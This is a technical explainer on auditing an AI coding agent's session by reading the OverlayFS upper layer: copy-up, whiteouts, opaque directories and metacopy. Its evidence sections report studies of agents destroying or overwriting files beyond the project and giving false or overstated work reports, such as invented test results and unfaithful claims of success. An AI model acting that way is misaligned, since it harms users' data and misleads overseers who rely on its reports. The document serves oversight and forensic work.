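# Reading the OverlayFS upper layer to list the files an AI agent session created, changed or deleted

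## What is an overlay filesystem, and why read its upper layer after an agent session?

OverlayFS is a Linux kernel filesystem that presents several directory trees to programs as a single tree. It reads from all of them but writes to only one. Container software depends on OverlayFS because it lets many containers start from one shared image without altering the image. If an AI coding agent runs inside the combined tree, the writable tree afterwards holds the agent's changes to the files there, whichever commands made them, and few other tools provide such a record.

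### Layers, lookups and listings

The tree that OverlayFS only reads is the lower layer, and the tree that takes the writes is the upper layer. The combined tree, where programs actually work, is the merged view. OverlayFS also needs a work directory, which the kernel uses, as ArchWiki's *Overlay filesystem* explains, to prepare files as they switch between layers. One command sets all of this up:

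```
mount -t overlay overlay -olowerdir=/lower,upperdir=/upper,workdir=/work /merged
```

If `/upper` starts out empty, `/merged` at first looks exactly like `/lower`. The layers are directory trees and need not be whole filesystems. According to Brown's *Overlay Filesystem*, the kernel's documentation, both can be on the same disk, and neither has to start at a filesystem's root. The lower layer may be read-only, a stack of several trees, or another overlay. The upper layer's filesystem must support extended attributes (explained below) and report the type of each entry in a directory listing, which rules out the network filesystem NFS. The work directory must be empty and on the same filesystem as the upper layer.

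Suppose `/lower` holds a small project with `README.md`, a credentials file named `.env`, and `src/main.c`. When a process requests `/merged/src/main.c`, the kernel first looks for `src` in both layers. If both have a directory with that name, the kernel merges them and looks for `main.c` in each. If only one layer has the name, the kernel uses the object from that layer. If both have it and at least one of the objects is not a directory, the upper one hides the lower one. To list a merged directory, the kernel reads the names in the upper directory, then adds any names from the lower directory that are not already on the list. The merged directory's owner, permissions and extended attributes come only from the upper directory.

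Under these rules, a deletion has to leave something in the upper layer. If `README.md` were just missing there, the lower layer's copy would show through, so the kernel adds a marker called a whiteout to hide it. When a process writes to a file that exists only in the lower layer, the kernel first copies the file into the upper layer (copy-up), and the write goes to the copy. Reading a file doesn't copy it.

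Brown explains how permissions behave by comparing an overlay to making a full copy of the lower tree and working in the copy, except that the copying happens at a different time. The comparison is also useful for understanding overlays in general. The agent gets what behaves like its own copy of the project, and the kernel makes that copy piece by piece, as the agent's commands need to write.

According to the Linux man-pages' *inode(7)*, an inode contains a file's metadata, such as its owner, size and timestamps. Directories store file names separately and map them to inodes, and one inode can have several names. An extended attribute is a named piece of data attached to a file in addition to its standard metadata. OverlayFS stores many of its markers as extended attributes, usually with names that begin with `trusted.overlay.`. Only a process with administrative privileges can set attributes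 with that prefix.

A mount makes a filesystem appear at a directory, so paths through that directory lead into the filesystem. Each mount namespace has its own list of mounts, so processes in different namespaces can see different directory trees (Linux man-pages, *mount_namespaces(7)*). An agent can therefore find the merged view at the same path where the user's editor still finds the original project.

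### What command text, agent reports and git leave out

A coding agent consists of a language model and a harness, the program that carries out the actions specified in the model's output. The harness usually provides built-in tools for reading and editing files, plus a shell tool that can run any command. The harness can log every command, but a command's text often doesn't show what the command does to files.

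Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, give the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. `cargo build`, the standard build command for Rust projects, also runs the build scripts of the project's dependencies, and a malicious one could read the user's SSH key and edit the shell's startup file while the visible command stays the same. Long commands are hard to read because they can contain a lot of code for a small change. To replace one word in one file, OpenAI's agent Codex wrapped the editing command `sed -i` in a script with an existence check, an error message and a search afterwards. Searching the log for dangerous words doesn't help much either, because a search for `rm` misses both `find -delete` and calls to Python's `os.remove`.

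The agent's closing message is the record that most users read. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such messages with the harness's log across 5,851 real coding sessions and 355,942 tool calls. The messages referred to about one action in eleven. When a language model tried to reconstruct just the log's tally of action types from the message alone, it recovered roughly a fifth. The one-in-eleven figure can understate what a message covers, because each claim could match at most one action, so a sentence about updating all the tests would count as a single edit. The log also includes reads and searches that few people would want listed. A summary can be short without being dishonest, but nobody can rebuild a list of changed files from one that omits most of what happened.

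What the message does include may also be wrong. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, annotated 435 work reports and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them, or 37.24%. "Unfaithful" here covers claims that the session's records fail to support as well as claims that they contradict. In a separate collection of 339 claims that agents had retracted or corrected after a user's challenge, 69.3% overstated the success of the task. In one of those cases an agent announced that it had repaired a database's initialization. The edit was real, but the new routine threw away every SQL statement it was supposed to run. A list of changed files would have confirmed the edit and shown nothing about the failure. So the upper layer can correct an agent's report on one kind of claim only, namely which files the session touched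 and which it left alone. (Both studies draw on the same public corpus, SWE-chat, and should not count as two independent samples.)

Git is a good remedy for tracked source files, but it doesn't cover every change. Plain `git diff` compares the working files with git's index, the staging area for the next commit, so it omits new files that nobody has added yet and changes that the agent has already committed. Git also skips the files listed in `.gitignore`, which Debian's *gitignore* manual page calls "intentionally untracked files". These are often build output and credentials such as `.env`. Git can print their names on request, but it has no earlier version to compare them with.

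Git also doesn't show changes inside its own `.git` directory. Docker's *Isolation layers*, a documentation page for its agent sandboxes, warns that hooks in `.git/hooks/` do not appear in `git diff` output. Hooks are scripts that git runs automatically at a commit or a push, so a hook that an agent wrote can later run with the user's own privileges. Zhong and colleagues point out that because `.git` is an ordinary directory, an agent can delete or overwrite the history that any comparison depends on. Git doesn't track files outside the repository either. Tracking everything the agent can write to would mean scanning and hashing far more than the project, which Zhong and colleagues consider too resource-intensive.

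Some harnesses keep their own record of file changes. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves checkpoints that a user can rewind to, but these include only edits made with its file-editing tools, not changes made by shell commands. They usually also omit edits made by subagents, the helper agents that a session can start.

### The YoloFS study of agent filesystem misuse

The best evidence on the kinds of damage agents do comes from the same paper by Zhong and colleagues, presented at the operating-systems conference SOSP in 2026. Before building YoloFS, a filesystem designed for agents, they studied 290 public reports of agents misusing their file access between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues, 31 from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts, and 11 from the US National Vulnerability Database. They excluded duplicates and cases in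 which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

They then sorted the reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits with a demonstrated working attack, and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated impact. To label the reports, they analysed 100 by hand and wrote definitions from them. An AI agent applied the definitions to all 290, including the first 100 as a cross-check, while the researchers reviewed its output and refined the definitions. The impact figures cover the 207 incidents and exploits, and each percentage excludes reports where the relevant fact was unknown.

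Writes made up 44% of the harmful operations, such as replacing source files with placeholders or cutting files down to zero bytes. Deletions, including those of entire drives, made up 39%, and leaks of secrets made up the remaining 17%. The harm reached outside the project in 42% of reports: system files in 15%, the user's other files in 14%, and secrets in 13%. In one case, an agent installing a server corrupted a settings file and then deleted it, losing every server configuration and token in it.

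In 68% of the reports where the agent's reaction is known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In 21% it recognised the harm and apologised, and in 11% it gave a false account, such as invented test results. Where the outcome is known, 23% of cases ended with all the data permanently lost and 17% with some of it lost.

These numbers are a useful guide to where to look when reading an upper layer. The layer can hold changes from overwriting and deletion, which together make up 83% of the operations, but it can't show leaks, because reading a file leaves no copy there. The 42% is a reason not to place the overlay over the project directory alone.

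The study cannot show how often any of this happens, because nobody knows how many sessions ran without incident over the same two years. People post about a wiped drive and rarely about a stray edit to a configuration file, so severe and visible harm is probably overrepresented. Reporting bias has an even stronger effect on the finding that 83% of users noticed the damage immediately, because a user who never notices damage never reports it. The cases in which the victim stayed unaware came from security researchers. Claude Code accounts for 97 of the 290 reports and Copilot for 28, but these counts are little evidence of which is safer unless we know how many people use each and where they complain.

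Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that 1,148 of the 355,942 tool calls they studied, or 0.3%, matched patterns for irreversible commands such as forced pushes, hard resets and recursive deletes. Because this count relies on command text, it includes the harmless removal of a build directory and misses a Python script that empties a data folder. The rate of actual file damage per session remains unknown.

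### Mount, run, stop, read

The simplest version of the method starts by mounting an overlay with the user's files as the lower layer and an empty directory as the upper layer. The agent then runs inside the merged view. When it has finished, you stop all of its processes so that they can't make further changes, then read the upper layer and compare it with the lower one.

People already do this with single commands. *ShellVis* (2026), a paper on live programming for shell scripts, describes a Linux tool called `try`, which runs a command over an overlay, reports which files it modified, and then offers to apply the changes to the real system. *Caruca* (2025) presents a system that derives specifications for opaque commands by running them and observing the effects. The system mounts an overlay over each top-level directory, runs the command, and compares the upper layer with the original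 files. It sorts the differences into seven kinds, including files created, modified, removed, or replaced with a directory. An agent session is longer and messier than one command, and a single upper layer keeps only the combined result, so a temporary file that the agent created and later deleted does not appear. This limitation was one of the reasons for building YoloFS.

The comparison with the lower layer is not optional, because an entry in the upper layer is not yet a change. Copy-up happens when a process opens a file for writing, and Brown notes that it may turn out to be unnecessary, if the process then leaves the data alone. Copy-up also creates any parent directories that the upper layer lacks. In the small project from above, a session might leave these entries:

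| Entry in the upper layer | What happened in the session | After comparison with the lower layer |
|---|---|---|
| `notes.txt` | The agent wrote a new file | Created |
| `src/` | The kernel needed a place for `main.c` | No change |
| `src/main.c` | The agent edited the file | Changed |
| `.env` | A program opened the file for reading and writing but wrote nothing | No change |
| `README.md`, as a whiteout | The agent deleted the file | Deleted |

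The raw listing has five entries but only three changes. A reviewer who treated every entry as a change would wrongly accuse the agent of altering a credentials file whose contents are unchanged.

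## What does the upper layer hold after a file is written, or only has its metadata changed?

The upper layer normally holds a complete copy of the file in both cases. OverlayFS doesn't store differences, so editing one line or changing the permissions leaves a full-sized file there. Opening a file for writing without changing it has the same effect, as with `.env` in the example layer.

### What triggers copy-up

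Opening a lower-layer file for writing triggers copy-up. So does running `chmod` or `chown` on it, setting a new timestamp or a new extended attribute, or giving it another name through a hard link or a rename. Brown notes that creating a symbolic link to the file doesn't trigger copy-up. Writing to a device file or a named pipe doesn't either.

The kernel copies a file to the upper layer when a program requests a change or write access, even if nothing would change. The kernel function that handles `chmod` and `chown` starts this copy-up before it applies the new value, and it never compares that value with the old one. Running `chmod 644` on a file that already has mode 644 therefore produces a full copy. Many programs also open files with more access than they need. The `sqlite3` command opens a database for reading and writing by default, so an agent that runs one `SELECT` query leaves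 a copy of the whole database in the upper layer.

The shell command `: > big.log` and `truncate -s 0 big.log` leave the same empty file in the upper layer, but only `truncate` makes the kernel copy the file's data. The shell command opens the file with a flag that discards its contents, so the kernel copies only the metadata. `truncate` opens the file for writing first and shortens it afterwards, so the kernel copies all the data and then discards it.

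### Copy-up, step by step

Suppose the upper layer is empty and a command opens `/merged/src/main.c` for writing. The steps below follow *copy_up.c*, the Linux kernel source file that implements copy-up, as of early 2026.

1. The kernel looks upwards from `main.c` for the nearest directory that already exists in the upper layer. It then creates the missing directories from the top down, here only `src`. Each new directory gets the lower one's owner, permissions, extended attributes and timestamps, but none of its contents.
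2. It creates a temporary file in the work directory.
3. It fills the temporary file with the lower file's data. It first tries to clone the data, which means that both files share the same disk blocks until one of them changes. If that fails, it copies the data in pieces of 1 MiB. Where it can, it skips holes, the stretches of a file that read as zeros and take up no disk space.
4. It copies the extended attributes, except for OverlayFS's own markers, and usually adds a marker called origin.
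5. It sets the size, permissions, owner, access time and modification time to those of the lower file.
6. It links or renames the finished file into the upper layer. The program's writes now go to this copy.

Brown's documentation describes a slightly different order, with basic metadata before the data. The source code copies data before extended attributes because writing to a file makes the kernel remove `security.capability`, an attribute that gives a program special privileges when it runs.

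The file gets its final name only in the last step, so the upper layer never shows a half-copied file during normal operation. If the disk fills up or someone kills the process, the kernel deletes the temporary file but not the parent directories from step 1, so a failed write can leave an empty directory behind.

Once the copy exists, OverlayFS gives programs largely direct access to it. An upper file therefore looks the same whether the agent reached its final contents in one edit or fifty.

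### Entries without a change

Parent directories are the most common entries of this kind. One edit to a file six levels down can add six of them. After placing a copy in a directory, the kernel tries to restore the directory's access and modification times, so a directory that is there only to hold copied files usually keeps its old dates. The directory also gets an attribute named `trusted.overlay.impure`, which marks it as a directory that may contain copied-up objects. The agent didn't set this attribute, so a comparison of extended attributes should ignore every name that begins with `trusted.overlay.` or with `user.overlay.`, the prefix generally used on mounts made by unprivileged users.

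If a program opens a file for writing but never writes to it, the copy in the upper layer has the lower file's contents and modification time but a new change time (ctime). Unix systems update the ctime whenever a file's data or metadata changes, and programs can't set it to a chosen date through the usual calls. Layton (2023) changed the copy-up code to update the ctime explicitly, because the POSIX standard requires this when a program sets the access and modification times.

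If a file has the same modification time in the upper and lower layers, its contents are probably unchanged, but only comparing the contents can confirm this. Ignoring every upper file with a matching time would filter out most accidental copies, but it could also hide real edits. Any process that owns a file can set its modification time, so an agent could edit a file and then restore the old date with `touch -d`. Some tools also preserve dates routinely.

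Copying can also introduce small metadata differences. If the upper filesystem doesn't support an extended attribute, the kernel drops it and continues, unless it is an access control list or security attribute, in which case the kernel returns an error. The kernel also doesn't set the immutable and append-only flags on the upper copy, because they would stop it from linking the copy into place. It stores them in an attribute called `trusted.overlay.protattr` and applies them in the merged view. Someone who compares the two layers directly could therefore wrongly conclude that the agent had removed a file's protection.

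### The origin attribute

The marker from step 4, `trusted.overlay.origin`, normally holds a file handle for the lower-layer object and an identifier for its filesystem. A file handle lets a filesystem find an inode without its path. The kernel uses the handle to look up the original inode number, so the file can keep that number in the merged view after the copy-up.

For a reader of the upper layer, the attribute is evidence that the kernel made this object by copying something from the lower layer. A process working in the merged view can't easily fake that, since setting the attribute on the upper file takes administrative privileges and direct access to the layer. (With the `user.overlay.` prefix, direct access and ordinary write permission are enough.) To see the attribute, run this as root:

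```
getfattr -d -m '^trusted\.overlay\.' -e hex /upper/src/main.c
```

An ordinary user gets no output from this command even when the markers exist, because Linux shows `trusted.` attributes only to privileged processes.

The absence of the origin attribute proves much less. According to Brown's documentation, the kernel stores an origin on every copy-up, but in the source code it does so only for directories, files with a single name, and files that the overlay indexes. The index is an optional feature that lets hard-linked names keep sharing one file after copy-up. Without it, a lower-layer file with two or more names gets no origin. Copying such a file breaks its connection with the other names, according to Szeredi's *ovl* commit (a recorded change to the OverlayFS source code). The copy starts with the same data and metadata but is otherwise a new file.

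Goyal, who wrote the metacopy feature described below, wanted an origin on hard-linked files too, so that the kernel could find their data later. Goldstein (2017), in *[PATCH 1/7] Create origin xattr on copy up for all files*, objected that the index would become inconsistent if two upper inodes pointed to the same lower one. The 2026 source code still leaves the attribute off hard-linked files. Some package managers, such as pnpm, install packages by hard-linking files from a shared store, so an agent that patches one of these files leaves an upper copy with no origin.

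The attribute can also be present but empty, which a comment in the Linux kernel's *util.c* explains as "copied up but origin unknown". This happens when the lower filesystem doesn't support file handles, or when whoever mounted the overlay lacked the privilege to use them.

| Object in the upper layer | Origin attribute |
|---|---|
| Copied-up directory, or copied-up file with one name | Present, with a file handle |
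| The same, in an overlay mounted by an unprivileged user | Present but empty |
| Copied-up file with several names, index off | Missing |
| Copied-up symbolic link in an overlay that uses `user.overlay.` | Missing |
| File that a process created during the session | Missing |

The table includes the symbolic link because Linux doesn't allow `user.` attributes on symbolic links, and the kernel ignores the resulting error. A script that classified every upper file without an origin as newly created would be wrong in the third and fourth rows. It would also misclassify files saved by editors that write a new file and rename it over the old one, because the path existed before the session but the new file never went through copy-up. To determine whether a path is new, a script needs to check what the lower layer has there, and can use the origin only as supporting evidence.

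### What a whole-file copy costs

Suppose the lower layer contains a 10 GB disk image and the agent runs `chmod 600` on it. On an ordinary filesystem, this changes a few bytes of metadata and finishes at once. In an overlay on ext4, which can't clone files, the kernel copies the whole file into the upper layer in pieces of up to 1 MiB, so the upper layer grows by 10 GB.

If the drive reads and writes at a steady 500 MB/s, reading the image takes 20 seconds and writing it takes another 20. The copy takes at least 20 seconds if the two overlap perfectly, and about 40 if they don't overlap at all. Caching in memory can't hide the writing time, because the kernel waits for the data to reach the disk before it puts the copy in place. Lv's *ovl* commit of March 2026 explains that without this wait, which a program would request by calling `fsync`, a system crash could leave an upper file that contains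 only zeros.

The `chmod` command doesn't return until the copy is complete. The kernel copies the file in pieces and checks between them whether someone has killed the process. A harness that kills commands after a time limit would stop the copy, and the agent's next attempt would have to start over. On a nearly full disk, `chmod` can fail for lack of space, which would puzzle an agent or a person who didn't know about the overlay. After a successful copy-up, later changes to the same file take no more time or space than usual.

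Copying a file to the upper layer takes almost no time, and initially almost no space, if both layers are on one filesystem that supports cloning, such as Btrfs or a suitably formatted XFS. A disk image that is mostly holes also copies quickly, provided the lower filesystem can report where the holes are.

In large trees of small files, the waits for `fsync` add up. At an assumed 2 milliseconds per `fsync`, a recursive `chmod` over 20,000 files spends 40 seconds waiting for the disk. Kernel version 6.12 added another wait for every copied directory. Google's developers reported the slowdown, and Goldstein (2026), in *[GIT PULL] overlayfs fixes for 7.0-rc6*, called the original change "a sub-smart move". With the fix, the extra waits happen only under `fsync=strict`. Goldstein intended the fix for older long-term kernels as well.

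At the other extreme, the mount option `volatile` skips all of the waiting, which suits a session that can be rerun. After a crash, though, the upper layer of a volatile mount is no longer reliable evidence, and Brown recommends discarding it. The default setting keeps a copied-up file from reading as zeros after a crash, but the agent's own last edits may still be lost if no program called `fsync` on them.

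### Metacopy

Metacopy is an optional mode that avoids the 10 GB copy. When it is on, `chmod` or `chown` copies only the file's metadata to the upper layer and leaves the data in the lower layer. Goyal wrote it with containers in mind, according to the patch series in Szeredi's 2018 message. Container tools often ran `chown` over an entire image, which copied every file and prevented the containers from sharing one cached copy of the data in memory.

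The kernel marks a metadata-only file with the attribute `trusted.overlay.metacopy`. Brown's documentation spells it `trusted.overlayfs.metacopy` in one section, and a script that searches for that name will find nothing. The attribute's value is often empty, so a script should check whether the attribute exists, not whether it has a value.

The data follows when a process opens the file for writing. The kernel then copies the contents into the existing upper file and removes the attribute. A call that changes the file's length also forces a data copy. For the 10 GB image, the two modes compare as follows:

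| Command or action | Data copied, metacopy off | Data copied, metacopy on |
|---|---|---|
| Read the file | None, and no entry appears | None, and no entry appears |
| `chmod` or `chown` | 10 GB | None |
| Open for writing, write nothing | 10 GB | 10 GB |
| Append one line | 10 GB | 10 GB |
| `truncate -s 0` | 10 GB | 10 GB |
| `: > file` | None | None |

Metacopy can mislead anyone who reads the upper layer directly. The kernel gives the metadata-only file its full size but no data, so for a 10 GB file, `ls -l` shows 10 GB even though the copy takes up almost no disk space. Reading it under `/upper` returns 10 GB of zeros. A comparison tool that doesn't check for the metacopy attribute would report that the agent had wiped the file, when the agent had only changed its permissions. Zhong and colleagues collected real cases of agents destroying file contents, so a reviewer might well believe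 the false report.

Opening the same file through the merged view gives the right data, because the kernel combines the upper metadata with the lower contents. It is also safe to check for the attribute and read the data from the lower layer. Neither method works on a copy of the upper layer that has lost its extended attributes, which happens when someone archives it with a tool that doesn't save them. In such a copy, a file with new permissions looks the same as a file that the agent filled with zeros.

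Goyal's *ovl* commit, which added the mount option, left metacopy off by default, but whoever builds the kernel or loads the OverlayFS module can turn it on for every mount. The list of active mount options isn't a dependable check, because the option-printing code in Lv's commit includes `metacopy` only if its setting differs from the module's default. It is simpler to mount the session with `metacopy=off`. The upper layer then contains the full data of every file in it, though some `chmod` commands will be slow. Metacopy makes more sense if a session will change the owners of a very large tree and whoever reads the upper layer knows to look for the attribute.

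With an upper layer present, `metacopy=on` also requires `redirect_dir=on`, because a metadata-only file that moves to a new path needs a redirect, the attribute that records where its data is. The mount fails if the user explicitly sets `redirect_dir` to `off`, `nofollow` or `follow`. It also fails if the user combines `metacopy=on` with `nfs_export=on`, an option for sharing the overlay over a network.

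A metadata-only file also depends on the lower layer staying unchanged. If the user edits the original after the session, the upper file holds no copy of the old data, and Brown describes the overlay's behaviour after such an edit as undefined. The kernel can detect the change with fs-verity, which protects a file's contents with a cryptographic digest. With the mount option `verity=on`, the kernel stores the lower file's digest in the metacopy attribute and refuses access if the contents no longer match. This works only for files that already have fs-verity enabled. Few files in a working project do, because enabling it makes their contents permanently read-only. With the stricter `verity=require`, the kernel makes a full copy of any file without a digest.

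Brown also warns against using metacopy with layers from an untrusted source. An attacker could prepare a file whose metacopy and redirect attributes point to another file in the lower layer, and gain access to that file's contents. A process without administrative privileges can't set these attributes on the local machine, but a layer from a USB stick may already contain them. The same caution applies to remounting an upper layer someone else sends for review.

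### Reads leave no trace

Reading a lower-layer file doesn't update its access time. Brown lists this as one of the ways OverlayFS departs from POSIX, which requires the update. An investigator therefore can't use the access time of a private key in the lower layer to tell whether the agent read it, because the old date remains either way.

In the Linux 4.11 source, OverlayFS updates access times only for files that have an upper copy. An access time later than the copy-up can show that some process read the file after it was copied. Most Linux systems update access times only occasionally, to save disk writes, so an old access time doesn't rule out a read. The reviewer's own tools can also change the access time by reading the file for comparison, so a reviewer who wants to use access times should record them before opening any files.

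## How does the upper layer record deletions?

The lower layer's copy of a file stays visible unless the upper layer has an entry for it, so OverlayFS has to mark deletions explicitly. Brown describes two kinds of marker. A whiteout hides one name, and an opaque directory hides everything the lower layer has under the same path. Some deletions leave neither marker and can be found only by comparing the upper layer with the lower one.

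### The whiteouts that the kernel creates

The kernel's own whiteout is a character device with the number 0/0. A character device is a special file that normally connects programs to a driver, and its two numbers identify the driver and the device. No real device has the number 0/0. After an agent deletes `README.md`, `ls -l` on the upper layer shows something like this:

```
c--------- 2 root root 0, 0 Dec  5 10:12 README.md
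```

The Linux kernel handles deletions in *dir.c*, its source file for creating, renaming and removing objects in an overlay. It copies up the parent directory if the upper layer doesn't have it yet, then checks whether the lower layer has an entry with the deleted file's name. If there is no such entry, the kernel removes the upper file and leaves no marker. Otherwise, it prepares a whiteout in the work directory and moves it to the deleted file's path. It normally copies none of the file's data, so deleting a 10 GB disk image is quick and adds almost nothing to the upper layer. If the agent edited the file before deleting it, the whiteout replaces the edited copy, and the edits are lost.

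A whiteout preserves only the deleted file's name, so the old size, owner and contents have to come from the lower layer. The whiteout's own metadata can be misleading. The kernel creates the whiteout with the credentials of whoever mounted the overlay, so it usually belongs to root even if the agent ran as an ordinary user.

A whiteout's modification time doesn't reliably show when the agent deleted the file. To save inodes, the kernel creates one whiteout and hard-links it into place for each further deletion, so many whiteouts can share one inode and one modification time. That time is when the kernel created the shared whiteout, which may be hours before the agent deleted a particular file.

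A process working in the merged view can't plant a false whiteout, because the kernel refuses to create a 0/0 device there. If the upper layer started out empty and nobody wrote to it directly, each whiteout is good evidence that a name from the lower layer is gone. (A rename can also leave one at the old name.) This command prints the numbers and path of every character device, and the whiteouts are the lines that begin with `0:0`:

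```
find /upper -type c -exec stat -c '%t:%T %n' {} +
```

### The whiteouts that only other tools create

A whiteout can also be an empty regular file with the attribute `trusted.overlay.whiteout`, in a directory whose `trusted.overlay.opaque` attribute is set to `x`. The kernel recognizes this form but never creates it. Tools outside the kernel write it when they prepare lower layers.

Larsson's *ovl* commit added the format in Linux 6.7 for layers that are themselves stored on an overlay. A device whiteout doesn't work there because the outer overlay treats it as its own whiteout and hides it from the inner one. According to Goldstein's pull request, the format's only user was composefs, a tool for read-only filesystem images, when the kernel developers revised the format for Linux 6.8.

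The `x` on the directory saves the kernel from having to check the attributes of files in every directory it lists. According to Goldstein's commit introducing the `x`, the kernel doesn't check for it in the upper layer, where nobody expects such whiteouts. A zero-size regular file in a session's upper layer is therefore almost always an empty file. In a lower layer built from container images, the same kind of file can mean that something was already missing before the session began.

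Scripts need to read the value of the opaque attribute, since `x` hides nothing by itself and `y` hides a whole directory's lower contents.

### Opaque directories

Suppose an agent has trouble with a JavaScript project's dependencies and runs `rm -rf node_modules`, followed by `npm install`. The lower layer has a `node_modules` directory, and the kernel handles the two commands as follows:

1. `rm` deletes the contents one by one, and the kernel adds a whiteout for each lower-layer name to the upper copy of the directory.
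2. `rm` then removes the directory, which looks empty in the merged view. The kernel discards the upper copy along with the whiteouts inside it, and puts a single whiteout named `node_modules` in its place.
3. `npm` creates `node_modules` again. The kernel prepares a new directory in the work directory, sets `trusted.overlay.opaque` to `y`, and exchanges it with the whiteout, which it then deletes.
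4. `npm` writes the new packages into the opaque directory.

If the session ended after step 2, a single whiteout would record the deletion of the entire tree. After step 4, that whiteout is gone, and only the attribute on the new directory hides the old files.

If the old directory had 12,000 files, the new one has 11,950, and 11,900 paths appear in both, the upper layer contains 11,950 files and one opaque marker. The paths of the 100 deleted files are not in it. To find them, a reader has to list the lower directory and subtract the paths that exist in the upper one. Subtracting the lower paths from the upper ones gives the 50 new files, and comparing contents at the 11,900 shared paths shows which files changed. A reader who overlooked the marker would assume that the 100 deleted files were still there.

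Similar commands can leave different traces. `rm -rf node_modules/*` keeps the directory, so the upper layer gets a whiteout for each entry that the shell's `*` matched. Deletions inside an opaque directory leave no whiteouts, because the directory already hides its lower-layer contents.

### Opaque directories without a deletion

A new directory can also be opaque. When a process creates a directory inside one that exists in both layers, the function `ovl_create_upper` in *dir.c* may set the attribute to `y` even if the lower layer never had anything at that path. A comment in the code describes this as "just an optimization". According to Goldstein's original commit, it saves the kernel from looking for the same name in every layer below the new directory, which helps when there are many lower layers.

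Yurkov (2021) ran into problems with the optimization and proposed removing it in a patch titled *do not set overlay.opaque for new directories*. In the patch's example, someone creates a directory through the overlay, unmounts it, and adds a directory of the same name to the lower layer. After the next mount, the files in the lower directory stay hidden. Goldstein asked whether this happened in real deployments, and Yurkov said it did, on devices at work. Under the compromise they reached, the kernel marks new directories only on mounts with features that already rule out changing the lower layer between mounts.

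In the Linux kernel's *overlayfs.h*, those features are `index`, `metacopy`, `redirect_dir=on` and `xino=on`, and any one of them is enough. The kernel's build settings can turn some of them on by default, so they may be active even if the mount command doesn't mention them. Under these settings, running `mkdir -p build/obj` at the top of the project marks `build` but not `obj`, because `obj`'s parent, `build`, doesn't exist in the lower layer.

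Some markers of this kind still appear with all four turned off. If a program creates a directory called `pkg.tmp` and renames it to `pkg`, the kernel marks `pkg` as opaque if its parent directory exists in both layers. Installers often work this way so that nobody sees a half-finished directory.

An old kernel bug could produce false markers too. When the kernel copied up a directory that was opaque in one of several lower layers, it copied the opaque attribute with it. After a remount, the upper directory hid files that should have been visible. Szeredi fixed this by leaving the attribute out of the copy.

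An opaque marker on a directory hides anything the lower layer has at that path. Whether the session deleted something depends on what the lower layer has there. If it has nothing, the directory is new.

### Replacements and changes that cancel out

The upper layer holds only the final state of each path, so a later action can remove the trace of an earlier one:

| What the session did | What the upper layer holds at that path | Result after comparison |
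|---|---|---|
| Deleted a lower-layer file and wrote it again | A regular file | Changed, or no change if it is identical |
| Replaced a lower-layer file with a directory | An opaque directory | File deleted, directory created |
| Replaced a lower-layer directory with a file or symbolic link | The file or link, without a marker | Everything in the old directory deleted |
| Created a file and deleted it | Nothing | Nothing |
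| Created a file where it had deleted one, then deleted that too | A whiteout | Deleted |

Deletions are easiest to miss when a file or link replaces a directory. An agent might run `rm -rf node_modules` and then `ln -s ../shared/node_modules node_modules` to reuse another project's packages. The link replaces the whiteout, and the kernel doesn't need an opaque attribute because anything other than a directory always hides whatever is at the same path in the lower layers. Thousands of files disappear from the merged view, but the upper layer contains only the link. A script that looked only for whiteouts and opaque directories would report no deletions.

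Git often deletes files and then restores them. If an agent deletes `src/main.c` and then restores it with `git checkout`, the upper layer has an ordinary file at that path. Its contents may match the lower layer's copy, though its modification time is usually new. It has no origin attribute, because the kernel didn't copy it up.

Temporary files are harder to trace. An agent may write a Python script, run it to edit forty files, and then delete it. The upper layer will contain the forty edited files but not the script. The only remaining clue may be the script's parent directory, which the kernel copied up to hold the new file. Creating and deleting the script changed the directory's modification time. A directory with a new modification time but no surviving changes in it suggests that something was there, but doesn't show what or how many files. If the agent also created and deleted the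 parent directory, this clue is missing too.

### Who can read the opaque marker

OverlayFS usually stores its attributes under the `trusted.overlay.` prefix, and a process needs the `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` privilege, which root normally has, to see them. The mount option `userxattr` changes the prefix to `user.overlay.`. On files and directories, `user.` attributes follow ordinary file permissions, so anyone who can read a directory can read its opaque marker.

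When a process without the privilege reads a `trusted.` attribute, the kernel returns `ENODATA`, the same error as for an attribute that doesn't exist, rather than a permission error. Gruenbacher's *xattr*, a commit to the kernel's general attribute code, introduced this behavior. Listing the attributes doesn't help either, because ext4 includes `trusted.` names only for privileged processes (Gruenbacher, *xattr_trusted.c*). Both checks require the privilege on the host, so a process that is root only inside an unprivileged container fails them too.

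Any user who can list a directory can see whiteouts made from devices, so a script without the privilege will still find many deletions and appear to work. In the `node_modules` example, though, it would report the 50 new files and miss all 100 deleted ones, without any error message.

To list the opaque markers in an upper layer with the default prefix, run this as root on the host:

```
getfattr -R -h -d -m '^trusted\.overlay\.opaque$' /upper
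```

An empty result could mean that there are no opaque directories or that the script can't read the attributes. Checking a directory that the kernel copied up, such as `src/` after an edit to `src/main.c`, can help tell which, because it should have an origin attribute. If that attribute appears to be missing, the script may lack the required privilege, may be looking for the wrong prefix, or may be reading a copy that has lost its attributes.

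If the overlay is still mounted, an unprivileged reader can also find deletions by comparing the lower layer with the merged view. The kernel applies all the deletion markers when it builds the merged view, so a lower-layer file missing from that view has been removed, however the upper layer records it.

With the `user.overlay.` prefix, any process that can write directly to the upper layer could remove an opaque marker, and the old files would then seem never to have been deleted. The agent should therefore reach the upper layer only through the merged view.

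### Deletions in container images

Container images record the same facts in a different notation. The Open Container Initiative (OCI), which maintains the common image format, describes it in OCI's *Image Layer Filesystem Changeset*. Each image layer is a tar archive of changes, and the markers in it are empty regular files with special names:

| Fact | Upper layer written by the kernel | OCI layer |
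|---|---|---|
| `README.md` is deleted | A 0/0 character device named `README.md` | An empty file named `.wh.README.md` |
| The lower contents of `src` are hidden | `src/` with the opaque attribute set to `y` | An empty file named `src/.wh..wh..opq` |

According to comments in an early version of containerd, a program that manages containers, the names come from AUFS, an older layered filesystem that Docker used. Ordinary files work better in archives because they need neither device support nor extended attributes. The OCI specification recommends a separate whiteout for each deleted entry but requires tools to also accept opaque markers. It represents added and modified files in the same way, so you have to compare them with the layers below to tell them apart, as with an upper layer.

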